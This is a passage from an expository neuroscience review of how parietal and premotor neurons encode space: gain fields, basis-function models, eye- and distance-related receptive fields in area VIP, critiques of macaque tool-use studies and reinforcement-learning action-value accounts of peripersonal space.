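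Area 7a neurons showed all three patterns. Zipser later wrote that the resemblance was unexpected and that the hidden units could account in detail for the properties of about half the neurons in the area. The network did not produce gain fields that peaked at one eye position, which made up 22 per cent of those recorded. Andersen and Zipser described their comparison of receptive fields as qualitative.

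The match does not show that the brain learns by back-propagation. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, trained a network on the same problem with reinforcement learning and obtained similar behaviour. Gain fields thus seem to be a solution to this problem under more than one learning rule.

### How fixed fields add up to a moving field

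An extension of the arm example shows how gain-modulated neurons produce a moving field. Two neurons have the same tuning curve as before, but one is centred at −15 cm and the other at +15 cm. As the arm moves from −15 to +15 cm, the gain of the left neuron falls linearly from 1 to 0, and the gain of the right neuron rises from 0 to 1. A third neuron adds their responses.

With the arm at −15 cm, the sum is 40 for an object on the left, 13 for one in the middle and 0.4 for one on the right. With the arm at +15 cm, the values are reversed. At these two positions, the sum behaves exactly like an arm-centred field, although neither contributing neuron has a moving field. But with the arm at 0 cm, both gains are 0.5, and the sum has two humps of 20.2 with a dip of 13 between them. An arm-centred field would have a single peak of 40 in the middle.

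More neurons are needed, and their gains must be nonlinear. If every gain is a linear function of arm position, the sum has the form $A(s) + c\,B(s)$, so the response with the arm in the middle is exactly the average of the responses at the two ends, however many neurons contribute. Suppose we add a neuron centred at 0 cm whose gain rises to 1 when the arm is in the middle and falls to 0 at either end, while the gains of the original two reach 0 when the arm is in the middle. The sum then has a peak of 40 in the right place at all three arm positions. With the arm halfway between two neighbouring positions, it has a single peak of about 30, also in the right place.

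Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, generalised this idea. Basis functions are a set of simple functions whose weighted sums can approximate a wide range of other functions, as sines and cosines do in Fourier analysis. They proposed that parietal neurons act as basis functions of retinal position and eye position:

$$h_i(r,e) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-r_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(e-e_i)/T}}.$$

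Each unit multiplies a Gaussian centred on its own retinal position $r_i$ by a sigmoid of eye position with its own midpoint $e_i$. The constant $\sigma$ sets the width of the Gaussian, and $T$ sets how gradually the sigmoid rises.

Their simulation used 121 units, one for every combination of 11 retinal positions and 11 midpoints. The researchers adjusted the weights of an output unit on 441 pairs of retinal and eye positions until its response was, on average, within 3 per cent of the target. One set of weights gave the output unit a head-centred field, and another gave it an eye-centred field using the same 121 units. Subtracting one sigmoid from another gives a gain that peaks at a particular eye position, although each sigmoid alone only rises. The arm example required a peaked gain of this kind for the neuron at 0 cm.

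Added constants cannot do the same work. If every unit responds as $f_i(s) + g_i(c)$, then any weighted sum of them has the form

$$\sum_i w_i\big(f_i(s) + g_i(c)\big) = F(s) + G(c),$$

which is again a tuning curve plus a constant. Its peak is at the same $s$ in every context, so a moving field requires units that combine stimulus and context in a nonlinear way. From published recordings, Pouget and Sejnowski estimated that at least 71 per cent of the parietal neurons tested met this condition.

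The nine eye positions tested are too few to distinguish a planar gain field from a gentle sigmoid. The distinction matters because linear gains do not form a basis, so the planar gain fields seemed to be a problem. Pouget and Sejnowski extrapolated the measured gain fields of 174 area 7a neurons beyond the tested range and found that many would stop firing within 40 degrees of straight ahead, which is within the eyes' normal range. Such a gain bends where it reaches zero, and their simulations worked equally well with gains of this kind. The estimate assumes that the neurons keep responding linearly outside the tested range, and the evidence for a bend at the maximum firing rate was weaker.

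Another difficulty is the number of units required. The simulation covered one dimension of retinal position and one of eye position. Adding the angle of the head at the same resolution would take 1,331 units, and an arm-centred field also requires the angles of the shoulder and elbow. Pouget and Sejnowski suggested that gain-modulated parietal cells could generate the premotor fields near the skin, but they simulated only the step from eye-centred to head-centred coordinates.

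In a shorter conference paper, *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, Pouget and Sejnowski wrote that it would be "arbitrary" to say that the 121 units encode positions in egocentric coordinates (relative to the observer's body), because the units encode several reference frames at once. This leads to a prediction about hemineglect, a condition in which people with parietal damage ignore things on one side. If the damaged neurons contribute to several reference frames, patients should neglect the left side of more than one thing, such as their own body and an object. Studies had found neglect in several frames, but Pouget and Sejnowski left open whether their model could fully explain it.

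### Moving and stationary fields in area VIP

The ventral intraparietal area (VIP) lies at the bottom of a groove in the parietal lobe and is connected to the premotor cortex. Many of its neurons respond to both sight and touch, especially touch on the face. In *Spatial invariance of visual receptive fields in parietal cortex neurons*, Duhamel, Bremmer and colleagues (1997) tested whether these neurons' visual fields move with the eyes. Two macaques looked at one of nine points, 10 degrees apart, while a white bar swept briefly across one small square after another on a grid of 49. This gave nine maps of each neuron's visual field, one for each eye position.

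To compare two maps, the researchers slid one over the other until they matched best, then divided the distance it had moved by the difference in eye position. Scaling a whole map doesn't change where it matches best, so gain doesn't affect this measure. The ratio corresponds to $k$, with the eyes in place of the arm and positions measured on the screen. The end points therefore have reversed meanings. A ratio of 1 means the field is fixed to the eyes, and 0 means it stays in place relative to the head.

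The 66 neurons ranged from head-centred to eye-centred. One had ratios of 0.01 for horizontal and 0.04 for vertical eye movements, so its field hardly moved on the screen. Another had a vertical ratio of 0.09 and a horizontal ratio of 0.55, so its field was nearly head-centred vertically but about midway between head-centred and eye-centred horizontally. A statistical analysis divided the neurons into a mainly head-centred group, with average ratios of 0.20 horizontally and 0.00 vertically, and a mainly eye-centred group, with averages of 0.88 and 0.79. Eye position also affected the strength of the response in 35 of the 66 neurons, in all parts of this range, so gain modulation and field movement often occurred together.

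Later experiments found fewer head-centred fields. Chen, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2014), in *Eye-centered visual receptive fields in the ventral intraparietal area*, followed up earlier work in which no VIP neuron had head-centred tuning for the direction of self-motion simulated by a large moving pattern. They found that visual receptive fields in VIP were eye-centred, and suggested that their monkeys may have paid less attention to the stimuli than those in the 1997 study. If so, a VIP neuron's reference frame itself depends partly on context.

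Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates*, mapped receptive fields at two eye positions for 280 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area and 242 in the frontal eye fields, which both help to control eye movements. The ratios averaged 0.68 in the first area and 0.65 in the second, or just over 0.7 when the researchers used only the most responsive parts of each field. Few of the neurons were fully head-centred. The researchers concluded that these areas must rely mainly on gain fields to represent positions relative to the head. Their monkeys could ignore the test stimuli, whereas an experiment that found more head-centred responses required the animals to look at them.

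The choice of test positions can also bias the result. *Motor-Related Signals in the Intraparietal Cortex Encode Locations in a Hybrid* reports a mixture of eye-centred and head-centred responses in 275 neurons, and argues that earlier studies had sampled receptive fields in a way that favoured an eye-centred reading. A single neuron can also use different frames for different senses. *Distinct spatial coordinate of visual and vestibular heading signals* (Yang and Gu, 2017) shows a frontal neuron whose tuning for the direction of self-motion shifted with gaze when the monkey saw the motion, but hardly shifted when it felt the motion through the balance organs of the inner ear.

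### Distance in area VIP

VIP neurons seem to treat depth differently from the other two dimensions of position. When an object is nearer or farther than the point the eyes are looking at, its image falls on slightly different places in the two retinas. This difference, called disparity, gives the object's depth only relative to the fixation point. To find its distance from the body, the brain also needs vergence, the angle between the two lines of sight, which increases as the eyes turn inwards to look at something close.

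If $\delta$ is an object's disparity, negative when the object is nearer than the fixation point, and $v$ is the vergence of the eyes, then $v - \delta$ is the vergence needed to look directly at the object. This angle determines the object's distance. A neuron tuned to distance would therefore respond as $f(v - \delta)$, and its preferred disparity would rise by one degree for each degree of vergence. Among the four cases, this would be a moving field with $k = 1$, with disparity as the stimulus and vergence as the context.

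In *Coding of egocentric distance in the macaque ventral intraparietal area*, Caziot, Fathkhani and Bremmer (2025) looked for such shifts in 113 neurons from two monkeys. The animals looked at a target at one of three distances while a pattern of dots appeared at one of seven distances, from 27 to 229 cm away. In 77 neurons, the response to a pattern at the same distance changed significantly when the vergence and disparity changed. Only four of the other 36 responded selectively to a particular distance, and none did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A distance-tuned neuron should also switch between preferring near and far disparities when the fixation point passes its preferred distance, but no neuron did after the same correction. With about nine trials per combination of distances, these tests could have missed small partial shifts, but they should have detected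 shifts as large as distance tuning requires in at least some neurons.

A model without shifts described the responses well, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured firing rates. The model adds separate contributions from motion, disparity and vergence, then converts the total into a firing rate with an exponential function. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, each signal scales the neuron's response to the others, which is gain modulation. By this analysis, 81 per cent of the neurons were tuned to disparity, 64 per cent to vergence and 48 per cent to both.

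The researchers then used the model in reverse to find the disparity and vergence most likely to have produced a given pattern of firing across all the neurons, and calculated the distance from these. The estimates were too large for the two nearest distances, 27 and 31 cm, and too small beyond 48 cm. People make errors of similar size when they judge distance with both eyes, and their errors also change direction somewhere between 40 and 50 cm.

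Caziot and colleagues recorded the neurons one at a time, so they built each population response by combining separate trials with the same vergence and disparity. This leaves out any correlations between neurons that fire at the same time. Successful decoding also doesn't show that later stages use the information, and the same is true of a probe on a language model.

Of the 58 neurons that clearly preferred one side of the fixation point, 45 preferred objects nearer than that point. "Nearer than the point of fixation" is a reasonable fixed description of these 45, because vergence changes how strongly they respond but does not reverse their preference. A single neuron's response doesn't show how far the object is from the body, because the fixation point could be at any distance. The population does encode this distance through the way each neuron's gain changes with vergence, but a list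 of preferred stimuli omits those gains.

Fixed labels can therefore be correct for every unit in a population whose output is relative to the body. The output's reference frame also depends on the weights later neurons use to combine the units, as in Pouget and Sejnowski's simulation. A premotor neuron's arm-centred field may result from such a combination. If so, its label has to include the arm, even if the labels of its input neurons do not.

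## What tool use does to the fields

A monkey holding a rake can reach food that its arm alone cannot. If a bimodal neuron's visual field lies around the brain's estimate of where the arm is, the field might come to cover the rake too, and the neuron's label would have to include the tool. Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996), in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, reported this kind of change. It is one of the best-known findings about tools and the brain, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that fields follow the arm.

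### Monkeys with rakes

Japanese macaques seldom use tools in the wild, and the experimenters needed about two weeks to train them to use a rake. When a food pellet landed out of reach, the monkey pulled it closer with the rake and picked it up with its free hand. The original experiment used two monkeys, as Makin and Krakauer (2023) note in *Against cortical reorganisation*, a critical review. The recordings came from the front bank of the intraparietal sulcus, the groove with area VIP at its bottom.

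Maravita and Iriki describe two kinds of bimodal cell in *Tools for the body (schema)*. "Distal" cells responded to touch on the hand and to objects near it, and their visual fields followed the hand. After the monkey had raked in food for five minutes, some of these visual fields covered the whole length of the rake. "Proximal" cells had touch fields around the shoulder and neck, and visual fields that covered the space within the arm's reach. After raking, these visual fields grew to cover everything within the rake's reach. The phrase "near the hand or the tool" would describe the distal cells' visual fields, and "within reach" would describe those of the proximal cells.

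The fields did not grow when the monkey only held the rake, so seeing a long object in the hand was not enough to cause the growth. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the growth faded once the monkey went back to using its hand. Cells with touch fields on the fingers showed no such growth. Maravita and Iriki suggest that this is because a rake extends the arm's reach but cannot pinch, and they ask whether a tool such as pliers would affect the finger cells.

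Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura concluded that the rake had become part of the monkey's "body schema", the brain's constantly updated record of the body's shape and posture. The group's *1996 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1996) links the change to the monkey's intention to use the tool. But the experimenters inferred the intention from the task, and a monkey raking in food also watches different things and expects to get different things than a monkey just holding a rake.

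### Mapping a field with dots

*Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons* (Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues, 2001), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes the mapping method in detail. While the monkey's hand rested on a table, an experimenter moved an object about a centimetre across through the space above it at about half a metre per second. A piece of food worked best. A magnetic tracker recorded the object's position every 15 to 30 milliseconds. Whenever the neuron fired at more than twice its spontaneous rate, the researchers marked the object's position with a dot, and they took the dense cluster of dots as the visual field. The monkey could look where it liked, and a camera recorded its gaze.

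The number of dots at a position $x$ depends on two things:

$$N(x) = T(x)\,q(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the time the object spent there and $q(x)$ is the rate at which the neuron produced spikes that passed the threshold. Dividing by $T(x)$ would give a response rate, but the published maps show the dots themselves. Iriki and colleagues argued that the threshold prevented false fields, because no cluster formed at the centre of the object's paths when a neuron had no visual response. This shows that background firing alone doesn't create an apparent field. If a neuron does respond, though, its dots will still be denser where the object passed more often.

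Most of these cells fired only when the object approached the part of the body where they responded to touch. A dot far from the hand therefore means the cell was already firing when the approaching object was there. If a field looks longer after raking, the cell may be starting to respond earlier in the approach.

The threshold also makes it hard to distinguish a larger field from a stronger response. Suppose a cell has a spontaneous rate $r_0$ and an added visual response that falls off with distance $d$ from the hand as $A\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. On average it passes the threshold of $2r_0$ when

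$$d < \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(A/r_0)}.$$

One of the published cells had a spontaneous rate of about 1.5 spikes per second. If such a cell had a $\sigma$ of 10 cm and a peak visual response $A$ of 6 spikes per second, dots would appear up to 16.7 cm from the hand. If the response doubled at every distance, dots would appear up to 20.4 cm away. The map would show a larger field, although only the gain had changed.

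A uniform increase in gain widens the field in every direction, so it cannot explain a field that lengthens only along the rake. It may better explain the proximal cells, whose fields grew over the whole reachable area. The contrast test that Graziano and colleagues used on premotor cells could have distinguished a change in gain from a change in shape, but it requires firing rates from repeated movements along the same paths. Makin and Krakauer object that the 1996 study did not measure the change in the field precisely, even though the hypothesis that the tool extends the hand predicts that the field should grow by as much as the tool adds to the monkey's reach.

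### The hand on a video screen

For the 2001 study, Iriki and colleagues trained four monkeys with the rake, then hid the table from them under an opaque panel. A camera filmed the hand, and over another two weeks the monkeys learned to retrieve food by watching the live image on a monitor. The rake was important in training because a monkey using its bare hand could simply grope for the food.

The researchers isolated 2,560 neurons and analysed the 261 that had both touch and visual fields. They tested these cells in stages:

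| Test | Cells with the effect |
|---|---|
| Monkey sees its hand directly: field stays around the hand | 227 of 261 (87%) |
| Monkey sees its hand only on the monitor: field lies around the image | 62 of 227 (27%) |
| Test object also appears only on the monitor: field stays around the image | 46 of 62 (74%) |
| Only a bright spot at the rake's tip remains visible: field lies around the spot | 9 of 18 (50%) |

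In the second test, the experimenter still moved the object near the monkey's real hand, so the animal might have heard a faint sound or felt the air move. In the third, the experimenter moved the object in a neighbouring room, and video equipment added its image to the picture of the hand. Sixteen cells lost their field on the screen. The researchers did not know why but suspected that the added image gave too little information about depth.

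They then enlarged, shrank or shifted the image of the hand while the real hand stayed still. In all 46 remaining cells, the visual field changed with the image. A uniform gain cannot produce this result, because the part of the screen the cell responded to moved. In this respect the monitor experiment is stronger evidence for a moving field than the rake experiment.

When the monkey used a rake on screen, the field lengthened along the image of the rake. The researchers gradually erased the picture until only a white spot at the tip was left, moving like a computer cursor. One example cell now fired less when the test object approached the hand's position and more when it approached the spot. It did not respond to objects near an identical spot that moved independently of the rake. In the area 5 experiments with a false arm, however, a strip of white paper in place of the arm had no effect.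 The difference may come from training, since the monkeys in the rake experiments had learned that the picture moved with their own hand.

In one monkey, the researchers recorded throughout the monitor training. No bimodal cell responded to the image on the screen until the animal had mastered the task on the thirteenth day, after which 20 of 48 did. They made one electrode penetration a day, so they compared different cells before and after training and did not see any single cell acquire a new field.

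Iriki and colleagues interpreted the fields on the screen as a sign that the monkeys recognised themselves. When a laser spot appeared on the image of the hand, the monkeys tried to pick it off with the other hand, and they pulled their hands back when a snake appeared beside the image. The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that training had created a new visual coordinate system for guiding the hand, but thought it less likely because the fields changed with the image even when the real hand stayed still. However, a coordinate system centred on the seen hand would also move with the image. The description "near the visible hand, real or on screen" fits the recordings whether or not the monkeys recognise themselves.

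Iriki and Taoka (2012), in *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, call these neurons "bistable or polysemous for the hand or the tool". They speculate that this flexibility originally helped the brain keep up with the slow lengthening of the arm during growth. A single rule about what the monkey reaches with would cover both the hand and the rake, so "polysemous" here differs from "polysemantic" as researchers apply it to units in language models.

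### Pliers that reverse the hand's movement

A 2008 experiment tested whether motor neurons follow the movement of the hand or the tool. Macaques learned to grasp with normal pliers, which close when the hand closes, and reverse pliers, which close when the hand opens. According to *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, some neurons in the primary motor cortex responded to the closing of the pliers, whichever kind the monkey was using, and others responded to the movement of the hand itself.

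If $s$ is the movement of the hand and $c$ is the tool, the first group prefers closing with normal pliers and opening with reverse pliers, while the second group prefers the same hand movement with both. If $s$ is instead the movement of the pliers' tips, the first group's preference stays the same across tools and the second group's reverses. A label such as "closing the hand" would be wrong for the first group with reverse pliers, but "closing on the object" would be correct for bare hands and both tools.

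The pliers experiment avoids some weaknesses of the rake experiment. Reversing the tool reverses the hand movement but keeps the goal and reward the same, so a general rise in arousal or in the expectation of food cannot explain why a cell's preferred hand movement changes. The result shows that a tool can change how a neuron's firing relates to hand movement, but the researchers recorded activity during grasping and did not map visual fields, so they did not show that visual fields grow along tools.

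Gallivan, McLean and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use*, ran a similar test on 13 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants planned to grasp a block or just touch it, using either the right hand or a pair of reverse tongs. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the plan from the pattern of brain activity before the movement, much as a probe is trained to identify a property from a network's activations. They then trained it on hand trials and tested it on tool trials, and vice versa.

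This transfer between hand and tool worked only in the posterior intraparietal sulcus and the premotor cortex. In the motor cortex and the front part of the intraparietal sulcus, the researchers could decode hand plans and tool plans separately, but a classifier trained on one failed on the other. In some other regions they could decode plans only for the hand, and in others only for the tongs. Successful decoding for both hand and tool doesn't mean a region represents them in the same way. Brain imaging also averages over many neurons, so a region without transfer could still contain some cells that follow the goal, like those in the monkeys' motor cortex.

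### Extension along the tool or attention to its tip

When someone uses a stick, the important events happen at its tip, so people tend to look there or attend to it. If attention strengthens visual responses around the tip, a neuron could start to respond there without the brain treating the stick as part of the arm. The gain would then depend on place as well as context, so that

$$r(s,c) = f(s)\,a(s,c),$$

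where $a$ is largest near the tool's working end. Suppose the cell with a spontaneous rate of 1.5 spikes per second also has a weak visual response of 1 spike per second at the rake's tip. The total of 2.5 is below the threshold of 3. If attention doubles the visual response there, the total rises to 3.5 and dots appear at the tip.

The comparison with passive holding doesn't rule out an effect of attention, because a monkey that isn't using the rake has little reason to attend to its tip. The contrast test couldn't rule it out either, because a gain that varies with location changes the shape of the response. Experimenters would have to direct the monkey's attention independently of tool use. The independent white spot in the monitor study comes closest to such a control, but it played no part in getting food, so it may not have held the monkey's attention.

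If the field stretches along the tool, visual responses should increase along the shaft as well as at the tip. If attention shifts to the tip, they should increase mainly there. An experiment with people measured how strongly lights at three distances along two hand-held tools interacted with touches on the hands. When the task involved the tips or the shafts, the interaction was stronger at the tips than in the middle of the shaft. When people used only the handles, it weakened with distance from the hands. These results fit attention to the tip better than continuous extension, although the experimenters concluded that the brain incorporates just the tips of tools in active use.

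Many such studies use the crossmodal congruency task. A participant feels a vibration at the thumb or finger and reports which one, while ignoring a light that may appear at the matching position or the other one. A mismatched light slows the response, usually more when it is on the same side as the vibrating hand. Maravita and Iriki describe a version in which people held two toy golf clubs with lights at the far ends. When participants crossed the clubs, lights on the opposite side interfered more, as they do when people cross their hands. This reversal became stronger with practice.

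*Does tool use extend peripersonal space?* (Holmes, 2012) re-analysed six published experiments and one unpublished experiment that used this task. The combined data broadly supported the earlier conclusion that tools do not literally extend peripersonal space, the space immediately around the body, but the effects were small and the experiments had low statistical power. Low power weakens the evidence on both sides, because a study likely to miss a real effect cannot provide strong evidence against one. Holmes also questioned whether the task can test the hypothesis at all.

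Holmes, Spence and colleagues (2008) used brain imaging to look for attention more directly in *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*. Participants held a 75 cm wooden rod and judged vibrations at its tip, about 60 cm from the hand. The researchers flashed lights on the left or right and told participants to ignore them and look straight ahead. The visual cortex responded more strongly to a light when the tip of the rod was beside it than when the tip was on the other side. This effect did not depend on which hand held the rod. Because the vibrations always came from the tip, the study cannot separate attention to the tool from attention to the place where the vibration seemed to come from. In most ordinary tool use, the relevant events also occur at the tip.

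Evidence from patients partly supports the idea of extension. One patient, P.P., ignored the left side of things close to her body. When asked to mark the middle of a line, she marked too far to the right if the line was near, but was accurate when she used a laser pointer on a distant line. When she used a long stick on the distant line, the error returned, as if the stick had made the line near. In another patient tested with the same two tools, however, the stick increased the error at both distances, so the act of reaching mattered rather than the distance.

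A third patient, B.V., often missed a touch on his left hand when a light appeared near his right hand, but did so less often when the light was farther away. He missed more touches again when he reached towards the distant light with a stick, but not when the stick lay on the table away from his hand. Maravita and Iriki take this as evidence that the stick had, in effect, brought the distant light closer to the hand. But B.V. had extinction, a condition that affects how stimuli compete for attention, and pointing a stick at the light could simply make the light compete more strongly.

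### Food, muscles and the meaning of embodiment

Makin and Krakauer object that the test object in the monkey recordings was food, and that the visual responses disappeared when the experimenters replaced it with an inedible object. A cell might therefore have been signalling the prospect of eating. A monkey can obtain distant food while raking, so this explanation also predicts a larger field during tool use and no change when the monkey only holds the rake. A related proposal, that these responses reflect the expected reward from an action, would explain the tool effect without any change in the body schema.

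The hand was immobilised during the test, but the researchers did not record small muscle contractions, so the cells might also have responded to the monkey tensing its arm or anticipating a touch. Graziano and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for the premotor cells and found bimodal neurons that still responded under anaesthesia. An anaesthetised monkey cannot use a tool, so this check cannot work for the tool-use effect, but an experimenter could record muscle activity during the test.

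Giving a monkey a rake can also change parietal responses for reasons unrelated to the length of its reach. In *Dynamic Social Adaptation of Motion-Related Neurons in Primate Parietal Cortex*, two monkeys sat at one table, and many of their parietal neurons responded mainly to movements of the animal's own right arm. When both monkeys received rakes and could compete for the same food, the share of such neurons fell from 65 to 17 per cent in one animal and from 61 to 35 per cent in the other. The researchers attributed this to social conflict. The result shows that conditions with and without a rake can differ in more than one relevant way, although the researchers were not mapping visual fields.

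Makin and Krakauer also cite imaging studies against embodiment, the idea that the brain comes to represent a tool as it represents a body part. The brain's responses to a litter-picker and to hands differed more in people who use the tool every day than in novices. Likewise, the brains of experienced artificial-limb users represented artificial limbs less like hands than other people's brains did. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that these studies measured responses to pictures or films, so the brain's systems for movement might behave differently.

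These imaging results are evidence against a strong form of embodiment, but not against larger visual fields, because a neuron could respond to objects near both the hand and the rake while other neurons distinguish the hand from the rake. For the same reason, evidence that a visual field reaches the end of a rake would not show that the monkey experiences the rake as part of its arm.

Research on people still treats embodiment as well supported. In *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, Zigrino, Zivi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies and found that tool use was the most common topic. In one experiment, after practising with a tool, participants pointed to the middle of their forearm as being closer to the hand than before, as if the arm had become longer. In another, practice with a rake had an effect for the hand but not for the foot. Zigrino and colleagues warn that differences in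 definitions and tasks make the results hard to compare. These experiments test how people judge or use their bodies, so they cannot replicate the finding about single neurons' visual fields.

### Why the tool evidence is weaker than the arm evidence

The main evidence for arm-centred fields comes from repeated measurements with a ball that had no value to the monkey, and from a test that separated changes in shape from changes in strength. The dot maps, from another laboratory, add some support because they also show fields that follow the hand.

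The same maps are less reliable for showing that a field has grown to include a rake. A field can appear to grow because the neuron responds more strongly, because it responds earlier to approaching food, or because the animal attends to the rake's tip, and active raking may produce all three effects. The monitor study rules out a uniform increase in response, but it came from the same laboratory and depended on extensive training with food. The pliers study provides good evidence that a tool can reverse a motor neuron's preferred hand movement. This makes a tool-dependent visual field more plausible but does not demonstrate one.

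A stronger test would record the same cell while the monkey just holds the rake and while the monkey uses it. In both conditions, a robot would move an inedible object towards the tip, the shaft and equally distant places beside the tool. If the field extends along the rake, the cell should respond near both the shaft and the tip. If attention is the cause, a cue should produce similar responses at a place with no tool. If the prospect of food is the cause, the inedible object should produce no response at any of these places.

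## Receptive fields as maps of the value of actions

Makin and Krakauer object that a parietal neuron may respond to food near a rake because the monkey expects to eat it. In *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space* (2018), Bufacchi and Iannetti use a similar idea to explain, in general, neurons and reflexes that respond to things near the body. They propose that these responses reflect the relevance of actions that create or avoid contact with an object, such as grasping a fruit or blinking at a fly. Distance affects the response because near objects are usually easier to touch and harder to avoid, but other factors affect it too.

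In 2018 they did not give a formula for relevance. The same group has since replaced relevance with action value, a quantity from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. An action value is the discounted reward the agent can expect from taking an action in a given situation, where "discounted" means that later rewards count for less.

### Influences other than distance

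According to Bufacchi and Iannetti, the recordings do not support the idea that the space near the body is a bubble with an inside and an outside, as researchers often describe it. Most bimodal neurons respond less and less as an object moves away, and experimenters drew the edge of the field at an arbitrary response level. Some neurons respond less to an object right beside the skin than to one slightly farther off. Around 5 per cent of those in the ventral premotor cortex respond to objects beyond the monkey's reach, sometimes as far as the end of the room.

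Responses also depend on motion. About 80 per cent of neurons in area VIP respond more than twice as strongly to an object moving in their preferred direction, and some respond more strongly to objects moving away from the body. Elsewhere in the brain, some neurons respond more strongly to a snake than to an apple. In people, walking, tool use and frightening sounds can extend the region in which a stimulus affects responses.

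When tool use or walking increases the response to a distant object, researchers tend to conclude that the brain now treats far space as near. Bufacchi and Iannetti consider this inference circular. Moving an object closer increases the response, but other changes do too, so a larger response does not show that the brain places the object closer.

They illustrate their alternative with a person facing a crocodile near a tree. Climbing the tree becomes more relevant as the crocodile approaches, unless the crocodile is between the person and the tree, in which case running away is better. Without a tree, climbing is irrelevant wherever the crocodile is, and running becomes more relevant. A map for each action could show how relevant it is for every position of the crocodile. Removing the tree would change both maps, even with the crocodile at the same distance. A neuron that helps prepare climbing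 would therefore have a receptive field that depends on the tree.

### Deriving a field on a grid

Iannetti, in a talk also titled *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, argued that such fields follow from two assumptions: living agents experience reward when they contact objects, and they act to maximise reward. A small grid shows how. The body occupies one square at the bottom, and an object falls one row per step. Contact pays a reward of 1, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, use a standard rule that adjusts the value $Q$ of action $a$ after every step:

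$$Q(z_t,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(z_t,a) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z_{t+1},a')\Big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the situation at step $t$ (the positions of the object and the body), $r_t$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the agent can only stay where it is, all values start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. When the first object lands on the body, the value of staying when an object is one row above the body rises to 0.5. As the second object falls, the value for two rows above becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, because the object moves next to the row that already has a value. The third object raises the value for three rows above to 0.10. The field grows outwards from the body until the values directly above it settle at 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Values in every other column stay at zero, because objects there never reach the body.

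The agent can now stay or step one column left or right before each fall. An object $d$ rows up leaves time for $d$ steps, so the agent can catch it if it is within $d$ columns of the body. If the agent always takes the best action, the value is $0.9^{d-1}$ in all of these columns and zero beyond them. If it first steps left, it can catch objects in fewer columns, because a wrong step may leave too little time. In the table, column 0 is directly above the body and negative columns are to its left.

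| Rows up | Value if the agent can make contact | Columns: agent can only stay | Columns: agent takes the best action | Columns: agent first steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 1 |

These values do not depend only on distance. An object one row up and two columns to the right has a value of 0, while an object three rows up and three columns to the right has a value of 0.81, even though it is farther away.

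Away from the edges of the grid, the values depend only on where the object is relative to the body. If the body moves two columns to the right, the pattern of values moves with it. A unit that signals one of these values therefore has a moving field with $k = 1$, although the update rule does not use distance from the body.

The fields have sharp edges here because the object's path is certain. If the object instead falls straight down or diagonally to either side, each with probability one third, and the agent can only stay, the value declines more gradually with distance, which is closer to the pattern in most recorded neurons. Three rows up, the value is 0.21 in the middle column and 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03 at one, two and three columns to the side. Directly above the body, it is 0.33, 0.30 and 0.21 at one, two and three rows up.

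Changing the object or the reward reproduces other influences that Bufacchi and Iannetti list. For an agent that can only stay in place, an object four rows up has a value of 0.9 if it falls straight down at two rows per step, compared with 0.73 at the original speed, because contact comes sooner. An object that rises away from this agent has a value of 0.

If the reward for contact is 3 instead of 1, every value triples, so valence (how good or bad the object is) acts as gain modulation. If the reward is −1, as it might be for a snake, an agent that can step aside can stay put without penalty until the object is one row above it. The value of staying therefore has a different spatial pattern for a snake than for an apple.

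With a tool that reaches two rows above the body, contact happens two rows higher, so the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 now apply to objects three, four and five rows up. The values change only after the agent has touched objects with the tool, which partly fits the finding that monkeys' fields did not grow when the animals just held a rake. But those monkeys had already trained with the rake. If they had stored its value, their fields should have grown as soon as they held it again, unless they distinguished holding the rake from having a use for it. For an agent that can only stay, the new values lie beyond the tool's tip and not beside its shaft, so it is hard to tell whether the stronger responses that experiments find at the tip reflect action value or attention.

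### Networks that learn the values

Bufacchi and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks to estimate these values. Given the positions of the objects and the body part, the networks output the values of moving left, staying and moving right. The work has since appeared in *Nature Neuroscience*, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial neural networks reveal how peripersonal neurons represent the space*.

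When a network controlled a limb and a face at once, some of its units responded to objects near the limb and others to objects near the face. The peaks of the limb units' fields moved with the limb. The share of units whose responses depended on an object's proximity rose from 28 per cent in the layer nearest the input to 39, 45 and then 68 per cent in the layer nearest the output. The value fields extended farther for faster objects, and they grew with a tool only after the agent had trained with it. Agents also began to act at a greater distance from objects of higher value.

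The increase towards the output makes sense, because the best action depends on where the object is relative to the limb. The brain may have a similar order, since receptive fields follow the arm in the premotor cortex but not in area 7b, which Graziano and Gross suggested is an earlier stage.

The researchers fitted their model to data from 21 published experiments by eight research groups, including the recordings of Graziano and colleagues along the robot's four paths. These fits are weaker evidence than predictions made in advance, because the researchers adjusted the model numerically to match the data. The fits still show that one kind of model can fit both firing rates in monkeys and reaction times in people.

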